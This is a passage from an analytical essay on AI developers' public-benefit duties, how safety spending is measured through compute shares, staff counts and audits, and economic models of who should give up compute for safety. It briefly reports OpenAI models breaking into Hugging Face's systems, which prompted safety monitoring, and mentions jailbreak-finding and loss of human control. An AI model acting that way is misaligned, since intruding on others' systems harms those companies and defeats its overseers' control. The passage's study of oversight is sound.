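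The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed a different way to define a company's purpose. In a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they argued that shareholders care about more than money and that managers should pursue what their shareholders want. Friedman had suggested that shareholders could do good with their own money after the company had paid them. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if a company's profits can be separated from the damage it does. Often they can't, because preventing damage can be far cheaper than repairing it.

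Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $100 million and prevent an expected $300 million of harm to strangers. If the company skips it and pays out the money, the shareholders can't buy back the lost safety for $100 million. The safeguard would cost an investor who owns a millionth of the company $100, which many people would probably accept. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on such policies. A vote produces a definite commitment, such as a minimum safety share, and people can later check whether managers kept it.

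The drawback is that shareholders decide how much other people's safety is worth. People who own no shares have no vote, although they bear much of the risk. Even shareholders may have little influence at an AI developer. At Anthropic, the founders and a trust the company set up to protect its mission effectively choose the directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

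Perhaps the best reply to the vagueness critique comes from the law of negligence. The duty to take reasonable care is about as broad as the duty to benefit humanity, yet courts enforce it every day. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave it a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the chance of an accident without it, and L the loss that the accident would cause. This has much the same form as the inequality for delaying a release. In an earlier case about tugboats that went to sea without radios and lost their barges in a storm, Hand decided that the owners could not excuse themselves by pointing out that most other tugs had no radios either. A developer that tests its models no less than its rivals do would get little comfort from that decision.

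The duty of "reasonable care" became clearer because people who had suffered losses could sue, judges explained their decisions, and boat owners could read the explanations and buy radios. Neither ruling made the words themselves more precise. "For the benefit of humanity" could become clearer in the same way if someone outside the company could bring cases and someone else decided them. However, courts mostly rule after an accident, which is too late for the disasters that worry AI developers most. To help prevent those disasters, outsiders would need to be able to contest a company's precautions before it releases a model.

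### Who can enforce the balancing duty

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Business Roundtable's signatories by writing a public purpose into their charters under Delaware law. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists what Anthropic's directors may pursue together: shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

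Delaware law does not assign weights to these interests. Jensen said this arrangement would leave managers without an objective, and the legal test for directors is correspondingly loose. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and make a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors who had read competing estimates of the risk could probably defend either a 2% or a 30% safety share. Anthropic told investors that its own board has this kind of latitude and might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour, as CNA reported in *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

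Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, alone or as a group. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the company's conduct endangers them, because directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but CNA notes that the law requires no independent audit.

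A pension fund could easily meet the $2 million threshold at a company as valuable as Anthropic, but almost everyone else would find it hard. Anthropic's own employees may be among those best placed to meet it. NPR reported that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each. Even if that total includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion apiece, the average for the rest is probably well over $2 million, although some of it may be in shares that employees do not yet fully own. An engineer who thought the board was neglecting safety might therefore be able to sue, though a ruling in her favor could well reduce her own wealth.

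Few cases have tested the law on public benefit corporations, so directors and shareholders have little precedent to guide them. The online marketplace Etsy gave this uncertainty as one reason for not becoming one in 2017. But in 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that such a company need not get the highest reasonable price for its shares when it is up for sale. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Twitter's directors would have breached their duty if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they thought him the wrong owner. He said directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer for that reason.

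The legal form therefore protects directors who want to put safety ahead of money, but does little to compel those who don't. Anthropic seems to have recognised this when it created its trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said the trust was meant to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to strike the balance.

OpenAI's 2025 charter has a stricter rule. On questions of safety and security, its board must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' interests. This removes one of the competing interests that Jensen complained about, since directors cannot openly trade safety for profit. But they can still trade safety for other benefits to humanity. A director who expects AI to cure diseases could vote for an early release without considering shareholders at all.

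### Anthropic's five pillars

Courts have said almost nothing on this question, so a company's own reports are the main place where its public purpose could be made specific. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is an attempt to do this. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith", and says that Anthropic will report every year, twice as often as the law requires. The report divides the charter's purpose into five "pillars" and defines success for each in a sentence. The right-hand column below adds examples of results that an outsider could count as failure, which are illustrations and not Anthropic's own tests.

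| Pillar | Anthropic's definition of success | A result that could count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Companies can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms | Outside testers find that a released model could probably cause such a harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulation enforces | In 2028, a major developer can still lawfully release an untested model |
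| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace | Democracies lose the lead, or keep it at the price of a more dangerous rivalry |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | AI brings unprecedented growth, and prosperity lets every person pursue a good life | By 2035, growth is no faster than in earlier booms |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Transformative benefits reach people everywhere, and opportunities are distributed | By 2035, the poorest countries have gained almost nothing |

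The definitions describe the world Anthropic hopes for but set no dates, so in any given year the company can say it has not got there yet without admitting failure. The same is true of most worthwhile goals. Anthropic also has much more influence over some pillars than others. Daniela Amodei acknowledges that the company controls some outcomes directly and can achieve others only with partners. If growth were disappointing, nobody could say how much Anthropic was to blame.

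Anthropic has more control over the safety pillar than over the others, and the pillar's definition is fairly demanding. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of success, because the company might have been lucky. The opinions of its own researchers are perhaps more informative. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track" to have one. By that account, Anthropic is some way from its first goal. But the definition does not specify how much progress the company should have made by now, so the gap does not count as a missed target.

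The pillar on law is easier to check, since a country either has a statute or it doesn't, but it is difficult to decide which laws would advance it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei pointed to the company's support for a California law on frontier AI and to his own call for a government power to block releases. Anthropic could describe both the draft bill and the California law as steps towards safety "backstopped by law". To judge whether the company's lobbying had helped or hindered, a reader would have to look at what each measure required.

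The remaining pillars have Jensen's problem, because each combines several goals. Tighter controls on chip exports might help democracies keep their lead but also worsen relations with China, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh a longer lead against peace. The prosperity pillar includes both growth and every person being able to pursue a good life. On a strict reading, this goal is bound to go unmet for decades, because one person left in poverty would be enough to fail it. On a looser reading, almost any period of strong growth would count as progress. Opportunities could also be "distributed" equally or very unequally.

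Anthropic supports these goals with examples and numbers, some of which are stronger evidence than others. Daniela Amodei writes that, with help from the company's model Claude, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, which is a direct before-and-after comparison. She also writes that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, but to judge the benefit, we would need to know how many were fixed before attackers could exploit them. In Burkina Faso, dashboards built with Claude showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Claude helped uncover this gap, and a local team is investigating it but may not be able to close it.

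Davis reproduces the end of the safety chapter, where Anthropic concedes that safeguards against attackers can also block defenders and researchers. Anthropic runs programmes that verify legitimate users in biology and cybersecurity, but the review can take days or weeks, and the programmes are not available on every plan or platform. It has reduced the number of mistaken blocks, but "many legitimate researchers still encounter blocks". Dario Amodei was blunter in his reply to Calvin, saying that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors use them as a selling point.

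This disclosure is useful because it identifies people who lose out because of a safeguard. Yet a biologist who waits three weeks for permission has not suffered a severe, irreversible harm, so her wait does not count against the pillar as Anthropic defines it. The company could easily turn the admission into a standard by promising, for instance, that by a certain date it will verify nine out of ten qualified applicants within three days and publish the result. Critics could then argue about whether three days was good enough, and everyone would know if the company had missed its target.

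Anthropic already writes some of its safety goals in this way. In February 2026 it pledged to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it declared the goal complete after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September on its filters for biological weapons. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but an outsider who obtained the comparison could check whether the company had succeeded.

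## How much do AI companies spend on safety, and what does it compete with?

A promise to devote a minimum share of resources to safety is easy to check only if people know what total the share is based on. Developers and outside analysts have released several percentages, and nearly every one is based on a different total.

| Developer | Figure | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% | Safety work, 13–20 July 2026 | Compute for AI research |
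| Anthropic | About 12% | Safety work, same week | Compute for research led by AI |
| OpenAI | 5–10% | Reported move to safety, September 2026 | The company's compute |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Extra compute for monitoring, August 2026 | Compute for the work it monitors |
| OpenAI | 20% | 2023 pledge for research on aligning superintelligence | Compute it had secured by then, over four years |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI | About 3% | Safety staff, March 2026 | Employees |

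OpenAI's percentage is about three times Anthropic's, but the two companies measured different things, so the figures don't show that OpenAI devotes about three times as much of its compute to safety.

### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic published its own initial figures. It estimated how much of its research compute went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to El Comercio's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*. Safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried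 out itself.

Anthropic calls these figures conservative. Soni reported for Reuters that the company counted the compute for work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it less likely to mislead a doctor and also more useful to her. If Anthropic judged the two effects equal, the 6% would include none of the compute for that training experiment.

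Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on people's expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers uses almost no compute, while training a large model uses an enormous amount. A company could therefore devote a small share of its compute to safety but a much larger share of its researchers' time.

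Anthropic's 6% is conservative compared with a rule that splits shared work evenly, but may be high compared with the rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal to slow AI by moving compute out of capability research. Dean and Larsen would count compute as capability if it had any positive effect on capabilities. Anthropic presumably counted a project as safety if it helped safety a great deal and capability a little. Dean and Larsen would count that project as capability, so under their rule the same week's figure could only stay the same or fall.

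The two percentages also put a limit on how much of the research compute AI-led work was using. Let q be that fraction, and x the safety share of the remaining research compute. If the AI-led work is part of the research total, as it appears to be, then

0.12q + x(1 − q) = 0.06.

AI can't have led more than about half of the research, because the safety share of the research that people led would then have to be negative. If AI led a quarter of the research, the safety share of the research that people led was 4%. So the research that people led had a lower safety share than the research that AI led. Perhaps this is because people still launch the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work and use many chips, but Anthropic's figures alone aren't enough to tell.

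A single week is a small sample, since a large training run could have lowered the safety share or a pause between runs could have raised it. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would help, and says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Comparing companies will be harder because developers have no standard method, according to Business Today, which also notes that using AI to evaluate AI's work risks error.

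Two news reports misstated Anthropic's figures for safety compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The range was a share of research compute, not all compute, and it covered several kinds of research rather than one kind of oversight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, a figure unrelated to safety. Anthropic's accounts show that Bloomberg's error could misstate the company's safety spending by hundreds of millions of dollars.

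### What else the chips could do

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, which a company must submit before it sells shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the company's financial statements that at most 38% of its compute spending served paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan points out that these are shares of dollars spent and that the larger share includes some safety work.

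*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The article estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

If 6% of that $5.93 billion went to safety work, Anthropic spent about $360 million on compute for safety in six months, or 4% of its total compute bill. This figure is rough because the week in July fell just after the half-year ended, some of the internal use was not research, and a share of chip time may differ from a share of dollars, since short-term compute typically costs more per unit. It also leaves out salaries and probably the safeguards that run while customers use the model. If safety had instead received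 6% to 12% of all Anthropic's computing resources, the total would have been $540 million to $1.07 billion.

Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and says in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the short run, then, most extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. One more percentage point of the total for safety would have been about $90 million over the half-year, and what Anthropic gave up would have depended on which use it cut.

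- Paying customers brought in $16.29 billion of revenue on $2.38 billion of compute, or nearly $7 for each dollar. At that average, $90 million less compute would have cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because the company could have turned away its least profitable customers first.
- Free users would have lost about a seventh of their service, or more if free access cost less than the $640 million maximum.
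- Capability research and the other internal uses would have shrunk by about 1.6%. No customer would have noticed that year, though later models might have arrived a little later.

The last of these would reduce Anthropic's current revenue the least, but a company that expects its next model to earn far more than its present one may see it as the most expensive. Gan has modeled when safety work should come at the expense of customers and when it should come at the expense of capability research.

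Safety's share of a company's total compute also depends on how the company divides compute between research and customers. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received 6% of research compute in both years, its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%. The drop would have come entirely from the company using a larger share of its compute to serve customers, though a critic could call it a retreat from safety. Conversely, a company that moved compute from customers to training bigger models would raise safety's share of the total if it kept safety at 6% of research compute.

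### OpenAI's percentages

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company was moving 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. This figure gives the size of the shift rather than safety's resulting share of compute. A developer that went from 2% to 10% and one that went from 20% to 28% would both have moved eight percentage points, but they would end up with very different shares. Chen's figure therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% without knowing OpenAI's starting share and which work it counted as safety.

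A month earlier, OpenAI had given a figure for the compute its monitoring uses. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring's share of a company's total compute therefore depends on how much work is monitored. For example, if a developer uses 100 units of compute and the monitored work takes 30 of them, monitoring adds 6 units, a little under 6% of the new total of 106. If the monitored work takes 5 units, monitoring adds 1, or about 1% of the new total.

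OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this monitoring, but they could still get slower service or wait longer for a new model because of it. How much of the cost counts as safety spending is also debatable. A system that stops agents from attacking other companies protects those companies, but it also protects OpenAI from lawsuits. Any firm running software this unpredictable would need something similar, so an accountant could reasonably class it as a normal research expense.

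In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years, and gave the work to a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, as a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint recounts. Leike said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

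The pledge was much weaker than the promise of "20% of its computing power" that the column describes and many people remember, because it took the 20% from a total fixed in 2023 while the company went on buying chips. A developer with 100 units of capacity could make such a pledge and set aside 20 for safety throughout the four years. If its capacity doubled every year, it would end with 1,600 units, and safety's share would fall to 1.25% even though the developer had kept its word exactly. If the pledge instead meant a fixed amount of chip time spread over the four years, the share would be smaller still.

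The pledge still had meaning, because a fixed quantity of compute is easier to plan around than a percentage of an unknown future total, and in 2023 nobody knew how much compute alignment research could use productively. But even as written, it was not a lasting commitment to give safety a fifth of OpenAI's resources, which some people had wanted.

### Counting the people

Staff numbers should better reflect safety work that needs few chips. The Bloomberg columnist asked the developers for theirs, but they declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 out of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

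The definition was fairly broad, covering work to align models with human values, keep them secure, and prevent them from harming users' mental health. Glass.ai also considered people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", bug bounty participants, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people are not employees in the usual sense, so the count could be too high in places. It could also be far too low, because many engineers don't describe their work online in enough detail to identify it. The column acknowledges that the count is only a rough approximation.

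OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low and declined to give better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing AI risk as their day job. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

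Anthropic's objection is plausible. An engineer who builds the system for running experiments may spend a third of her week limiting what AI agents can reach, and neither her title nor her team would show it. If a company has 1,000 engineers like her, a count of specialists misses the equivalent of more than 300 full-time safety staff. But a company whose engineers spend an hour a month on safety could make the same argument. Only the developers could tell the two cases apart, by surveying their staff or sampling their work, and they chose not to publish such data.

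Headcount is a poor guide to results. The column notes that a core team of about a dozen people, from a workforce of around 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which brought its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses the example to argue that technology companies get outsized credit for small humanitarian projects. But it also shows that a dozen good researchers with enough compute can accomplish a great deal, so one can't infer from a headcount of 373 that the safety work is inadequate. A better test would be whether important safety projects are going undone for lack of people, but outsiders have little way of finding out.

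### How relabelling changes the share

Much of the disagreement over these figures comes from work that serves both safety and capability. The standard example is training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also turned language models into products people would pay for. Deciding whether such work counts as safety spending requires either knowing what the staff intended or predicting what the work will eventually improve.

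Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with an imaginary developer. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research with minimal effects on capability, 4% for classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, and 21% for serving customers. The remaining 7% is idle. Research therefore takes 68% of the total. Let the 4% of non-capability research all be safety work, and suppose that 12 of the 64 points of capability research are shared work, such as training models to follow instructions and not to invent facts. If the company counts a fraction a of that shared work as safety, the safety share of its research compute is

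(4 + 12a) / 68.

The company can also change the total, or count the misuse classifiers as safety.

| What the company counts as safety | Safety compute | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only research, out of all compute | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Safety-only research, out of research compute | 4 | 68 | 6% |
| The same plus half the shared work | 10 | 68 | 15% |
| The same plus all the shared work | 16 | 68 | 24% |
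| All of that plus misuse classifiers, out of research and classifiers | 20 | 72 | 28% |

The safety share rises sevenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and fourfold even if the total stays the same, with no change in how the company uses its compute. To raise the share from 6% to 24% of research compute by changing its work, this developer would have to cut its capability research by nearly a fifth.

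A company can honestly report any of these figures if it explains what the figure includes. Research that does nothing for capability is probably the best measure of how much a developer gives up for safety, because the developer would have done most of the work that serves both purposes anyway. That shared work should still count toward the total amount of work that makes models safer. But a company that may choose its own definition each year can report progress every year, even when it has made none.

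Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that companies could not easily evade by reframing their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all their requirements, but they want something narrower so that developers can still use their remaining compute to improve safety and people outside the companies can still use the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss capability work. This bias makes sense for their purpose of slowing AI down. It would make a conscientious developer look negligent if the same labels were used to judge how much a company does for safety, so the two purposes probably need different labels.

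### What an auditable account would need

A useful account of safety spending would start from records of how chips were used. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log every workload's chip type and chip time, who ran it and when, and what code, data or model it involved. Developers would also record whether the results fed back into training and which jobs an AI agent had started, so that capability experiments launched from a project labelled as safety wouldn't go unnoticed. Each company would convert time on different chips into a common unit, use both AI and people to classify the workloads, and estimate its idle capacity.

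The company would then publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. These descriptions seem especially valuable because readers could judge whether the projects were really non-capability work. A third-party auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to include it in documents where false statements are penalized, beginning with the safety frameworks that California law requires and moving to financial disclosures or regulation with stronger penalties.

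An auditor would still face obstacles. The logs would omit conversations with customers whose contracts forbid storing them, so the auditor would have to classify that use without reading it. A company could also run capability experiments on chips the audit didn't cover. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of total compute, the audit could easily detect the change they have in mind, a cut in capability research from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, but it could not reliably detect a doubling of safety research from 4% to 8%.

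Their scheme would also need another category to measure safety. It divides research into capability and non-capability work, and the second group can include narrow product development as well as safety, so a company could reduce its capability share by redesigning its app. An account of safety would therefore have to list safety-only research, shared work, and monitoring separately, each with its total, so that readers could combine them as they see fit. It should do the same for staff time and money, since counting only compute would miss a researcher whose work needs little of it and an engineer who spends a third of her week on safeguards.

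Anthropic says that the outside evaluators it is bringing into the company will monitor measures like its compute shares. Earlier work by the nonprofit METR suggests what they could achieve. METR examined internal Anthropic data to estimate how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made the work harder for others to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for research methods but applies much less to compute shares, because a rival who learned that Anthropic devotes 6% of its research compute to safety would be no closer to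 building a better model.

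## Who should give something up to pay for more safety?

When compute is scarce, using more of it for safety leaves less for customers or capability research. Economists have begun to model which of these sacrifices improves safety more. Their results depend partly on facts about AI that nobody knows yet, and partly on how much weight each person's loss should get, which better data could not decide.

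### A model with three uses for compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, during which the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The developer's compute doubles every six months.

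Capability research has diminishing returns in the model, so halving its share slows progress to about 71% of the original pace. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, the takeoff period ends only 4.1 months later.

The catastrophe in question is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Every month with a powerful model carries some risk, because a model in use has repeated chances to do something its developers did not intend. Every gain in capability carries risk too, however slowly it comes, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. The hazard, or risk per month, is

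(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the risk of spending a month at the current level of capability, k is the risk of each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

At full speed, half of the safety learning comes from studying models the developer already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the safety share from 5% to 14.8% of total compute speeds up learning by only 36%.

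A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer. Customers may also lose only a fixed amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. In the main comparison, this budget is 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so the first cuts reduce it less than later ones. Taking 22% of their compute reduces the value by 11.5%.

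### Customers or capability research

The table compares full speed with two ways of using up the service budget. In both, the developer keeps the same split throughout the takeoff period.

| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% (assumed) | None |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
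| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

The last row has the lowest risk, and customers keep all their compute, but the delay in getting better models still uses up the service budget. Whether the regulator can choose that row depends on what happens to the chips when capability research ends.

If those chips can serve customers straight away, customers who had given up compute would see their share jump from 35.2% to 95%, and the value of their services would rise by 64%. Slowing research to make room for safety loses a lot of value by delaying that jump, so the best constant split is the middle row. But the freed chips might be poorly suited to serving customers, perhaps because the developer built its data centres for training. Customers' share would then return only to 45%, and the value of their services would rise by 13%. Delaying that smaller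 gain loses little, so the best constant split is the last row.

Gan calls the dividing line between these cases the funding threshold. Starting from the middle row, a further bit of safety compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the takeoff period ends. Below that share, it should come from capability research. Each point of compute taken from research reduces the hazard by about 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each dangerous level arrives. Above the threshold, the harm from the delay outweighs that advantage.

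The developer can also concentrate its safety work early. If it gives safety 25.8% of its compute for the first 30% of the capability gains and then returns to 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52.1%, and customers lose no more than in the middle row. What the developer learns early makes more of the later development safer, and setting aside a share of compute takes fewer services from customers while the stock of chips is still small.

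### What the last unit of service is worth

The square root is an assumption about how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, and other assumptions reverse the answer. Gan reruns the model with value proportional to compute raised to the power η. A low η means customers get most of the benefit from their first few chips, while an η of 1 means each additional chip is worth as much as the one before.

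| η | Value lost if customers' compute halves | Funding threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 240% | Capability research, in both cases |
| 0.5 | 29% | 63.5% | Depends on whether freed chips can serve customers |
| 0.75 | 41% | 43% | Customers, in both cases |
| 1 | 50% | 36.5% | Customers, in both cases |

A threshold of 240% means that research should give up compute whatever happens to the freed chips, since customers can never use more than 100% of the compute. A low η leads to this result because it increases the loss from continuing to take compute from customers and reduces the value of the jump at the end of the takeoff period. With the freed chips serving customers, the jump is worth about 36% when η is 0.25 and about 139% when η is 1.

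Gan describes the curvature as "a choice about how services are valued, not an estimate", but demand for language-model output provides some evidence about it. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy a little over 1% less in the short run. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to the buyer, η is close to zero and the resources for safety should come from capability research. But customers may respond more strongly over a longer period, and prices reflect only what people with money will pay. A clinic in a poor country may benefit greatly from a model while paying very little for it.

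The model also combines all services into one index, so an hour of compute spent helping a hospital counts the same as an hour spent writing advertisements. A regulator who cared more about the hospital could protect it and ration the advertisers, and would then see taking compute from customers as a smaller loss than Gan does. But the regulator would have to rank people's uses of AI, and many people would not trust a regulator to do that.

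Even if everybody accepted the square root, the answer would depend on capability research's starting share of compute. Above about 64%, taking a percentage point from research causes so little delay that research should give up the compute, whatever happens to the freed chips. Gan argues that Anthropic passed this level in the first half of 2026, when at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But the margin is narrower than it looks, because removing free users and roughly 6% for safety research leaves between 62% and 69%, and some of that was internal use unrelated to research.

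Gan has a second argument that does not depend on the 64% line. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab." It cannot meet all its customers' demand, and it apparently turns some of them away to keep compute for research, so it must value that research more than the revenue it gives up. It values the research partly because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals. A regulator has less reason to care about that and more reason to count the risk to everyone else, so it would probably cut research before rationing customers further. This seems right if the regulator can restrain the rivals too.

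### Where the 75% comes from

The risk levels in Gan's tables are assumptions. The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment would be. It also supposed that good regulation might lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. A different reading of the example would give different results.

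The assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed affects how much safety work helps, but not who should give something up for it. If that chance is 25%, the split in which customers give up compute lowers it to 16.3%, and if it is 5%, the same split lowers it to 3.1%. The funding threshold is 63.5% in all these cases, because multiplying every hazard by the same number does not change which source is better to draw on.

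Who should give something up depends partly on how productive safety research is. If it is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down mostly means spending longer with dangerous models while learning little, and customers should give something up even when freed chips cannot serve them. So in this model, Amodei's disagreement with people who doubt that an extra year would help is also about who should give something up.

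In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues after that, the chance of catastrophe is still above 99% under a split in which customers make the sacrifice. The model is therefore much better evidence about which sacrifice is smaller under the stated conditions than about how safe anyone would be after making it.

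### How much would be worth paying?

Gan fixes the size of the sacrifice and asks who should make it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes up the size itself. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who can spend part of her income to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. She should keep spending until the last dollar would bring her as much benefit in ordinary consumption as it does in a better chance of survival. This condition can be written as

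s / (1 − s) = e × d × v,

where s is the fraction of income she spends on reducing the risk, e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, d is the risk itself, and v is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of an average person's consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious e of 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income.

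Jones's full model gives larger numbers. He assumes a 1% risk within ten years, half of which money could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,400 a year for each American. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth $33,000 to each person alive, before counting any growth that AI brings.

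Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, while in a third of the runs the best amount was zero. Whether to spend anything depends roughly on whether

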